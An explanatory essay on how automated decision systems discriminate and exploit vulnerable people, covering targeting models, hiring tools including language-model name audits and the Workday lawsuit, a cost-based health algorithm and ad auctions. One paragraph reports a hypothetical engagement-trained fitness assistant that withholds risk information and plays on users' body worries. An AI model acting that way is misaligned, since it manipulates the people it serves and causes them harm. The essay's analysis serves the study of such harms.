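# Discrimination and exploitation by automated systems that decide how to treat individuals

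## What can go wrong when a machine decides how to treat each person?

An automated decision system is a computer program that determines how an organisation treats a particular person: which advert she sees, what price a website quotes her, whether an employer interviews her, or whether a benefits office investigates her claim. Most of these systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Shops, banks, casinos and government departments use these systems because each decision costs almost nothing and because they predict better than people do on many narrow tasks.

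An automated system that decides how to treat each person can discriminate by treating members of some group worse than other people. It can also exploit people, when the surest way to get a sale, a bet or a click is to pressure those whose addiction, debt or distress makes them vulnerable. Victims of discrimination are usually denied something, such as an interview or a discount, while victims of exploitation may get more offers than anyone else.

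### One decision, from record to response

An imaginary online drinks retailer runs a marketing bot, a program that decides each evening which customers to message and what to offer them. The retailer is the *operator*, the business that deploys the system and sets its instructions or goal.

The bot starts from records of what past customers ordered and at what hour, which messages they opened and which discounts they used. These records reflect the retailer's actions as well as the customers'. If the sales staff spent years mailing discount codes to a few prosperous districts, the records contain many examples of prosperous people responding to them, but almost nothing on how anyone else would have responded.

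Somebody then has to pick a *target*, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. The marketing director wants "good customers", but the database has no column for that, so the engineers use something it does record, such as whether a customer ordered within a week of getting a message. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) stressed this step in explaining the risks of data-driven hiring to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. An employer who wants the "best" applicants must first define "best" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and some definitions may disadvantage legally protected groups more than others.

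Orders within a week are a *proxy* for customer quality, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for another. The model's inputs can also be proxies for personal traits. Barocas and Selbst described a company, Evolv, that built a tool to predict how soon employees would quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Evolv knew that residential segregation ties this distance to race and removed it from the model, though other companies kept it in theirs.

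Once the engineers have records and a target, they can train the bot's *propensity model*, which predicts how likely a person is to do something (here, to order after a message). Training searches for the combination of recorded details that best separates the people who ordered from those who did not. These details might include the hour of the day, how closely one order follows another, or how sharply someone's buying jumps after a price cut. The model then gives each customer a score. At this stage the score is only a forecast, and the bot has not yet treated anyone well or badly.

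The system turns the forecast into treatment by choosing actions to raise a quantity called the *objective*. The objective is easy to confuse with the target, which is what the model predicts, because in a simple system people may call both "sales". The objective determines what the operator does with the prediction. Depending on its objective, the retailer could use the same score to find customers to press harder or customers to leave alone.

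Geoff Keeling and Christopher Burr set out the general form of such a program in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). At any moment the user's online environment is in some state *s*, which encodes how she has behaved so far. The program can take any of several actions. If it takes action *a*, there is a probability *P* that the environment moves to a new state *s′*, and a reward *R* that the program collects if it does. The goal is to maximise expected reward, which for a single step is

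expected reward of *a* in *s* = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), summed over all possible *s′*.

For the drinks bot, the actions are the possible messages, plus silence. The new states include "ordered", "opened and ignored" and "unsubscribed", and the reward is the money from an order. The formula includes the chance of each response and its value to the retailer. It leaves out why a customer responds and what happens to her after the bottles arrive, unless the operator writes that into *R*.

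Operators can at least monitor for such problems. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of an AI sales agent, treats honesty and customer welfare as outcomes as important as revenue. The study excluded every site that sells age-restricted products, so it offers no evidence about drinks shops.

In the last stage, the customer orders or does not, and the system records the result. Keeling and Burr explain that some programs of this type in effect experiment continuously, trying out content and repeating whatever brings in reward. Earlier mistakes can therefore persist or grow. Districts that get few offers generate little evidence about how their residents respond to offers, so a mistaken low score may never be corrected. And if a customer responds to a late-night discount with a large order, the program becomes more likely to send her another.

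### Discrimination and exploitation

If the retailer's prosperous districts are also mostly white, the discounts go mostly to white customers. In law, a *protected group* is a group of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. A rule has a *disparate impact* when it is neutral on its face but has worse results for such a group. The retailer's discounts can have a disparate impact without anyone intending it. The database doesn't need a column for race either, because postcode and purchase history together may carry much of the same information. According to Barocas and Selbst, this sort of discrimination nearly always arises from the data mining itself and programmers seldom intend it, which is also why it is so hard to trace and to explain to a court.

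A customer who depends on alcohol has a *vulnerability*, a condition that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. Her orders come close together and late at night, and she reliably orders again after a price cut. The bot has no field for "alcoholic", but it ranks her near the top because people with her pattern of orders tend to buy, and many of them buy because they find it hard to stop.

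This is *exploitative targeting*, which means choosing an action for a person because her vulnerability makes the action more likely to succeed. A program has no motives, so "because" here refers only to cause. The customer's dependence raises the chance of an order, which raises the score the system uses to select the message. If the same customer had no dependence, the message would go to somebody else.

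Discrimination and exploitation can also be deliberate, at least in principle. Barocas and Selbst considered an employer who uses obscure proxies for race to hide a prejudiced policy. They judged this the lesser worry, because discrimination in hiring is already so hard to prove that the employer would gain little from hiding it this way. That reasoning does not apply well to exploitation. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice hurts his own business, whereas a retailer whose software finds the most compulsive customers makes money from them, and so has an ongoing reason not to look too closely at who they are.

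Operators have a weak defence if they simply didn't check how their system treats people. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an AI system may manipulate people because its developers intended it to or because its objective was badly specified. They imagine a fitness assistant rewarded in training for keeping users engaged. It withholds information about the dangers of excessive exercise and plays on users' worries about their bodies, and the users injure themselves. Presumably no one at the company wanted this. But Gabriel and colleagues count indifference to a person's interests, as well as ill will, among the hallmarks of impermissible influence, and an operator can be indifferent without any bad intent.

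Catalogues of AI risk do not yet fully account for this. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier documents. It puts unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups in one domain, and targeted manipulation in another, with fraud and scams, under malicious actors and misuse. Separating discrimination from manipulation is right, but a heading that suits a swindler fits the drinks retailer poorly. The repository's other classification, by cause, works better because it records whether a harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, whatever the type of harm.

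### Persuasion and the casino's free bet

If picking people by their likely response were wrong in itself, nearly all advertising would be wrong. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish several modes of influence. *Rational persuasion* appeals to a person's reason, for instance by giving her reasons. An email telling a customer that a wine she liked is back in stock at a lower price comes close to this. *Manipulation* typically bypasses her reasoning by misrepresenting the facts or playing on a known bias. *Exploitation* takes unfair advantage of her circumstances, and it need not involve any falsehood. In their example, a traveller in the desert with plenty of water meets someone about to die of thirst and charges a high price for a drink. Both are better off for the sale, but it is still exploitation because the traveller gains unfairly from the other person's plight.

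Keeling and Burr describe a hypothetical online casino that could predict which users are addicted to gambling from signs such as how often they bet and how much their bets vary. It could then show those users a pop-up "free bet" each time their cursor movements suggest that they are about to leave. This would require only ordinary technology.

Most of those parts look harmless on their own. The free bet may be genuine, and the user can close the window. The practice is exploitative because its targeting rule sends the offer to people who have trouble stopping, just when they are trying to stop. A reviewer who read every message the casino sent might find nothing wrong unless she also knew who got each one and why.

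Gambling promotions can do damage even without such a rule. *Free bets are not free* (2026), a press release on a randomised trial, compares gamblers who received direct marketing with others who had opted out of it. The recipients made 23% more bets, spent 39% more and reported 67% more harms in the short term. The figures cover direct marketing in general and don't show how much worse the effects are when software selects recipients by their likely addiction. That question matters in practice because *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (2025) describes the industry as increasingly reliant on AI-driven marketing. Advisers to Britain's Gambling Commission, the betting regulator, recommended that operators report every year on their progress in directing free bets and bonuses away from problem and at-risk gamblers. An operator could do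 that by using much the same model as the imaginary casino's with the opposite objective.

Keeling and Burr also describe a YouTube recommendation program that leads a user to a new musical genre after predicting, from her tastes and those of similar users, that she will be receptive. They find this permissible, although, like the casino case, it relies on predicting how a person will respond. They attribute the difference to mental integrity, their term for the conditions a person needs to make authentic choices. These include having options, surroundings that let her weigh them rationally, and a stable set of beliefs and values. They place a third case between the music and the casino, a video app that starts a new targeted clip as soon as the last one ends, so that many users stay longer than they expected. They call this case neither obviously permissible nor obviously impermissible,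 and a good deal of commercial software probably belongs with it.

Whether a system counts as exploiting a vulnerability depends heavily on how broadly "vulnerability" is defined. Gabriel and colleagues note that the word can cover membership of a legally protected group, or a lack of adequate housing or income, and they cite an argument that most measurable psychological differences between people can be exploited. Under a definition that broad, a taste for unfamiliar music might count as a vulnerability, and the word no longer distinguishes the casino from the recommender. Tying it to influence against a person's own interests keeps it useful, but requires a judgement about what those interests are. That judgement is fairly easy for a gambler heading for the exit. It is much harder for a customer who enjoys a lot of good wine and can afford it, and whose order history may look very like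 that of someone who is dependent.

### Why a test for one failure can miss the other

The drinks bot, as described, both discriminates and exploits, using one database and one model. It withholds discounts from people who live in certain districts and pushes discounts on people who cannot easily stop drinking.

Suppose an inspector checks the retailer's bot for discrimination by comparing how often each racial group gets a discount, which is one of the simplest of the many measures of fairness. She finds a gap, and the retailer evens out the rates so that the bot passes. But the bot still favours dependent drinkers within every group. It may even do more harm than before, because the change has extended its late-night offers to dependent drinkers in districts that used to get few of them.

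Her test assumes that an offer benefits the person who gets it, which is a safe assumption for a job interview but false for a free bet sent to an addict. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) lists this problem among the criticisms of the standard group measures, which compare decisions across groups but leave out the consequences of those decisions. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made a related point through satire in *A Mulching Proposal*. They take an algorithmic system for turning elderly people into nutritious slurry and try to improve it by the accepted standards of fairness, accountability and transparency.

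A search for exploitation can miss discrimination. A team looking for harm to heavy drinkers will start with the customers who get the most offers and check what happened to them. Residents of the neglected districts get few offers and don't suffer that kind of harm, so the analysis may never include them.

Discrimination and exploitation can also affect the same people. If a vulnerability such as heavy debt is more common in a protected group, a lender's bot that offers expensive credit to indebted people will disproportionately target that group. A comparison of offer rates will show that the group gets more offers than anyone else, but an inspector who counts each offer as a benefit will wrongly record this as an advantage.

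## How does biased data make a system discriminate?

The drinks retailer's records were skewed because its sales staff had sought customers in only a few districts. Records can bias a model in other ways too, and the remedy depends on the cause. Most of the evidence in this section comes from hiring, where economists have measured prejudice for decades and a large American lawsuit over screening software is under way.

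### How records go wrong

The past decisions used to train a model may have been prejudiced. If an employer's managers used to pass over capable women, a model that accurately predicts which applicants they would have hired will reproduce that prejudice. A milder bias can arise without ill will from anyone now at the company. Anthony May, a lawyer interviewed for The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, imagined a firm whose executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse. Software that looks for people like them will favour lacrosse players, although lacrosse has nothing to do with the work.

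A model can also make more mistakes about a group because the training records include few of its members. Say a firm has records of 1,000 former trainees, of whom 950 went to school locally and 50 abroad, and different details on a CV predict success in each group. One possible rule classifies 90% of the local trainees correctly but only half of those schooled abroad, which makes 95 + 25 = 120 mistakes. Another gets 88% and 80% right, which makes 114 + 10 = 124. Training picks the first rule because it makes fewer mistakes overall, so applicants schooled abroad get a score that is right only half the time, even though every record is accurate. More records of trainees schooled abroad would help, whereas more records of a prejudiced manager's decisions would only make the model reproduce his prejudice more precisely.

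Sometimes the records measure groups differently. Imagine two warehouse teams whose workers are each late ten times a year. One supervisor logs eight of the ten occasions, and the other, who is friendlier with his team, logs four. If the first team is mostly Black and the second mostly white, a model trained on the log will predict a racial difference in punctuality that doesn't exist. The usual check on accuracy is to hold back part of the log and see how well the model predicts it, but the held-back part contains the same error. (Accurate records can mislead as well, as with a health-care algorithm that used past spending to stand in for illness.)

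Feedback from a system's own decisions is harder to fix. Just as the retailer learned little about the districts it neglected, an employer doesn't learn how the people it turns away would have performed. Suppose half of all applicants would do well in a job, whatever their group, and the first intake has 100 people from a large group and 10 from a small one. By chance, only 3 of the 10 do well (a result this low or lower happens about one time in six). The model then estimates the small group's chance of success at 30%, and the employer stops hiring from it, so it gets no new records that could correct the estimate. If 7 of the 10 had done well, the employer would have hired more of them and the estimate would have drifted back towards 50%. The employer therefore tends to correct its overestimates of a group but not its underestimates. It could break this loop by deliberately hiring some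 people with low scores, though few managers would want to propose that.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case is a prototype that Amazon abandoned. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The prototype marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured résumés with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

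Amazon's engineers edited the programs to ignore those terms, but this didn't guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company eventually disbanded the team. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The report on Amazon's hiring model does not quite establish that software learns managers' prejudice, though people often cite the case as proof. If the model rewarded résumés for resembling those of past applicants, it could penalise the word "women's" simply because few of those résumés contained it. Prejudice in earlier hiring would produce the same penalty. Nobody outside Amazon has the data to distinguish these explanations, or to say how many stars a woman typically lost in the model's ratings.

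### Why deleting the protected trait fails

Amazon's engineers tried to fix the model one word at a time. Some arithmetic shows why that is so hard, even when the model's data has no column for sex.

In a hypothetical example, an employer has records of 1,000 equally capable past applicants, 500 men and 500 women. Its managers hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Of the women, 200 went to women's colleges, but the managers didn't care about that and hired 30% of them too. The employer now deletes the sex column, trains a model on the remaining data, and interviews every new applicant to whom the model gives at least a 40% chance of being hired.

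If the type of college is the only field left, women's-college graduates score 30%, because the managers hired 60 of the 200. Everyone else scores 42.5%, because the managers hired 340 of the other 800 applicants (250 of the 500 men and 90 of the 300 other women). If the new applicants resemble the old ones, all of the men and 60% of the women get interviews.

Suppose the data also includes a field for career breaks, which 120 of those 300 women and 50 of the 500 men have taken, and that the managers again ignored them. Among people with a break, the managers hired 36 women and 25 men, or 61 out of 170 (36%). Everyone with a break now falls below the line. People with neither a break nor a women's college on their CV score 44%.

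| Fields the model has | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100% | 0% |
| Type of college | 100% | 60% |
| Type of college and career break | 90% | 36% |

Deleting the sex column did help, because no woman would get an interview if the system could use it. But adding the second field widened the gap from 40 points to 54. A real CV has hundreds of such details, and together they may identify an applicant's sex almost as well as the deleted column did. The college and the break had no bearing on ability or on what the managers decided, and they lower a woman's score only because they are proxies for her sex. Postcode can act as a proxy for race in the same way.

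An employer could try deleting every field that differs between the sexes, but many of those fields also contain information about who can do the job. And without the sex field, the employer can't easily check whether women are doing worse.

### What language models do with a name

Many employers can now give CVs to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which contains plenty of prejudice. Its developers then adjust how it answers, a stage called *post-training*. The two stages can have opposite effects on how the model treats applicants, so finding out which applicants the finished model favours requires an experiment.

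The standard experiment for measuring hiring discrimination predates hiring software. Researchers send employers pairs of fictitious applications with distinctively white or Black names and count who gets called back. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) did this in Boston and Chicago and found that applications with white names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

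Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for the name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 of these and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of white applicants. This is somewhat larger than the gap Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters.

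Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models for which Gao and colleagues had data on sex, ten favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, showed no clear gap on race or sex.

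Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the old bias and has since moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their before-and-after comparison has only one "before" model. The task also gave the models only a job title, a company, a place and a date, with no description of the work, and the OpenAI reasoning models had their reasoning switched off.

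In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, which agrees with Gao and colleagues, but gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated that these differences could shift the chance of getting a job by one to three percentage points. A single figure for race can hide such differences if Black women gain while Black men lose.

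In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made a hiring task for language models more realistic by adding company details and an instruction to be selective. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, even when given prompts against bias that had worked in simpler tests. Removing names would not have solved this, because the models could also infer race from details such as a college affiliation.

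Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the historical pattern using a different technique. They studied models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, without asking for a yes or no. White-associated names did better in 85% of their tests and female-associated names in 11%. One possible reason is that post-training changes a chatbot's answers more than it changes how the model measures similarity, but nobody seems to have shown that.

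Whether a language model is biased against Black applicants or in their favour depends on the model and the task. Most of the gaps are a few points wide, about the same size as those among human recruiters. A preference for Black or female names is still discrimination against other applicants. The direction of the bias has flipped between versions from the same company, so a bias audit of the kind New York City requires is informative only about the version it covered.

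Having a human recruiter make the final decision may not remove the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. People picked candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI help or when the system was neutral. When the system favoured one race, they went along with it up to 90% of the time.

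### Mobley v. Workday

These experiments used general-purpose models rather than the screening products that large employers buy. Workday, a Californian company, sells one of the most widely used, and Derek Mobley sued it in 2023. Mobley is Black, over forty and disabled. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and been rejected every time.

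Judge Rita Lin summarised the complaint against Workday in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Parts of the complaint closely match the mechanisms above. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its algorithms only on a company's existing staff, so the software keeps recommending similar people. They also allege that its Workday Assessment Connector tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them, which would be a feedback loop. Workday's lawyers replied in court that the tool only connects to other companies' AI features, but they introduced no evidence for this at the time.

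One plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can use proxies for disability, inferring illness from medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In June 2026 Judge Lin let this claim go forward on the procedural ground that she had already given the plaintiff permission to amend it.

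Workday denies the suit's claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a company spokesperson says that customers keep full control of hiring, that Workday rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The women's-college example shows that software can ignore a protected trait and still discriminate, though it doesn't show that Workday's software does.

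No court has found that it does, either. The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove:

- In July 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday is an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. A vendor of spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter applicants unfairly, she explained in a passage summarised on Mondaq, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.
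- In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for people over forty to join the age claim as a group. The test at that stage is little more than plausibility, and the only consequence was that possible members would get a notice. More than 15,000 people have joined.
- In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, she held that the federal law against age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against that ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

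In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, and offered their first broad statistics, which lawyers at Duane Morris described in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The plaintiffs' experts calculate that the rejection rate for Black applicants is more than 18 standard deviations from the rate expected without a disparity, and that the rate for women is more than 15. They also point to rejections that arrived at night and on weekends, soon after people applied, as a sign that no human had read the applications.

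A result of eighteen standard deviations rules out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap, because the figure also grows with the number of applicants. With a million people in each group, rejection rates of 90% and 91% would be about 24 standard deviations apart. The figure also doesn't show what caused the gap, which could be the software, the recruiters or differences between the jobs people applied for.

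In its reply of 10 November 2026, Workday disputes causation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that three separate products are at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence they ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same treatment, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence because most employers reject or ignore most applicants. A stronger test would compare rates to see whether the gap between groups is wider where the software is on.

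The data for that comparison are hard to get. Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over so far contain no ages. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not produce its own bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the company did not lose this protection by telling the public that it tests for bias. The judge also ruled that Workday need not produce its customers' applicant records, because it does not control them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records.

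Workday has asked Lin not to certify the classes and to break up the age group. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains, but each would need to show what the software did to their own applications. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

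## How can the wrong target discriminate even when the data are accurate?

A system can discriminate even if its records are accurate and its model predicts the target equally well for every group. This happens when the gap between the target and what the system's owner cares about is larger for one group than for another. The best-documented example is a tool that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care.

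### Ranking patients by cost

Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers try to give places to the patients who need them most, and many buy a commercial prediction tool to find them. By industry estimates in the late 2010s, such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year.

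Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these tools. They had the tool's inputs, target and scores, together with the patients' later medical records, a combination outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

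The tool took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It used these to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically referred patients who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

One common test of such a score is *calibration*. If *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome that matters, the score is calibrated across race when

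average *Y* among Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* among white patients with score *R*.

The tool roughly passed when *Y* was cost but failed when *Y* was illness. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

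Both results hold because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to cost as much and get the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Unlike the supervisors' log in the previous section, which undercounted one team's lateness, the cost records here could be entirely accurate.

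Obermeyer and colleagues give several possible reasons why the hospital spent less on Black patients. Even insured patients may go without care if they are poor and can't easily get transport, childcare or time off work. Black patients may trust doctors less, for historical reasons, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The hospital also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis. This would fit a pattern of late treatment, though Obermeyer and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributes to the $1,801 difference.

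Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places were at stake. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is an ideal because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool has to predict.

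They then trained three models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. The table shows the patients that each model put in its top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
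| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of patients flagged as high-risk who were Black. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have had some reason to prefer the original target. But these programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost would be a better target for that purpose than total cost.

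Doctors had the final say on most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

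These figures describe one tool as it stood in the mid-2010s, and the manufacturer had agreed to work on a better version. The problem seems to have been common, though the evidence for this comes from slides, which are much weaker evidence than a published audit. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the 2019 results and later work, reports bias "almost everywhere we looked", including in disease prediction and operational decisions.

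Other researchers have used the case to develop remedies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tests AEquity, a method meant to reveal a biased target from a small sample. With 1,024 patients, it could indicate which of the three targets above was least biased. AEquity compares only targets that have already been recorded, so it can't help a hospital that has only cost data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a tool selects. If distance from a clinic predicts spending but not illness, for example, adding it improves the forecast of cost but worsens the ranking by need.

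### How a platform chooses who sees an advert

Online advertising also uses a target that computers record almost perfectly, usually clicks. Unlike the hospital's tool, an advertising platform combines its prediction with a price, and either the prediction or the price can skew who sees an advert.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked on Facebook. The advertiser uploaded text and a picture, chose which users were eligible to see them, and set a budget and an objective such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook then bid on the advertiser's behalf. Whenever there was an advertising slot to fill on a user's screen, Facebook held an instant auction among the adverts she was eligible to see. The advert with the highest "total value" won. This value combined the bid, the estimated chance that people would respond, and an estimate of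 the advert's relevance to that user. An advert could therefore beat one with a higher bid if Facebook expected a better response to it.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an advert's value in the auction is the bid per click times the predicted chance of a click. An employer bids 50 cents per click to advertise a warehouse job to all adults.

| | Viewer | Predicted chance of a click | Value of job advert | Value of best rival | Advert shown |
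|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs | Man | 2% | 1.0 cent | 0.8 cents | Job |
| | Woman | 1% | 0.5 cents | 0.8 cents | Rival |
| Price differs | Man | 2% | 1.0 cent | 0.8 cents | Job |
| | Woman | 2% | 1.0 cent | 1.2 cents | Rival |

The employer asked for its ad to be shown to both sexes, but it reached only men, either because the platform expected women to click less or because other advertisers would pay more to reach women. The employer would need more data to know which.

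An auction can also magnify small differences. If the platform had put a woman's chance of clicking at 1.7% in the upper half of the table, the job advert would have been worth 0.85 cents and would have won. At 1.5% it would have been worth 0.75 cents and lost every time. Real rivals vary from moment to moment, which softens this effect, but a modest gap in predicted interest can still become a large gap in who sees the advert. (The same calculation sends a scam advert to the people most likely to fall for it.)

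### What happened to neutral job adverts

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test whether a platform skews who sees an advert when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. They first ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest, which suggests that advertisers with small budgets were losing the auctions to show adverts to women.

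For the job adverts, the researchers kept the budget, timing and target audience the same. They advertised eleven kinds of work, each with five different pictures, and linked to real job listings. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. All the adverts faced the same competition for the same people, so the price of reaching women or Black users can't by itself explain why the audiences differed so much between jobs.

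Facebook reports the sex of an advert's viewers but not their race. To measure race, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's regional breakdown of viewers as a proxy for race. But people in Charlotte may want different jobs from people in Raleigh, whatever their race. For housing adverts, the researchers controlled for regional differences by running each advert a second time with the regions swapped. They don't report doing this for the job adverts, so regional differences may explain some of the racial skew in who saw them.

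The housing adverts still reached different audiences. The audience for adverts for luxury rentals was about 73% Black, roughly the same as for a generic advert run for comparison, while the audience for adverts for cheap houses to buy was 51% Black.

To settle several lawsuits, Facebook had by then agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. Ali and colleagues point out that this doesn't change how the platform delivers adverts. It may even give delivery more influence, since an advertiser who can't narrow the audience leaves more of the choice of who sees the advert to the platform.

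### When women cost more to reach

Price seems to have mattered most in the experiment reported in *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website that gives information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The website ran an advert on Facebook in 191 countries that read "Information about STEM careers". Men and women over 18 were eligible to see it, and the initial maximum bid was 20 cents per click.

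Men received about 2.5 million views and women about 2 million. The gap was widest in the years when people build careers. Men aged 35 to 44 got 45% more views than women of that age.

Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations for why fewer women than men saw the advert. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%), so a real lack of interest among women didn't explain the gap. Women also used Facebook more than men did. If the algorithm had absorbed local prejudice, the gap should have been larger in countries where fewer women work or go to school, but it showed no clear relation to those measures.

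Lambrecht and Tucker then collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. Women cost more to reach, and the price difference was largest at the ages where the gap in views was widest. They suggest that this is because women make more of the household's purchases, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an advert were more likely to buy. A shampoo company's bid can therefore stop a woman from seeing a careers advert, although neither advertiser intended it. Tucker told Scientific American, in *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that "a cost-minimizing algorithm will choose not to show ads to them".

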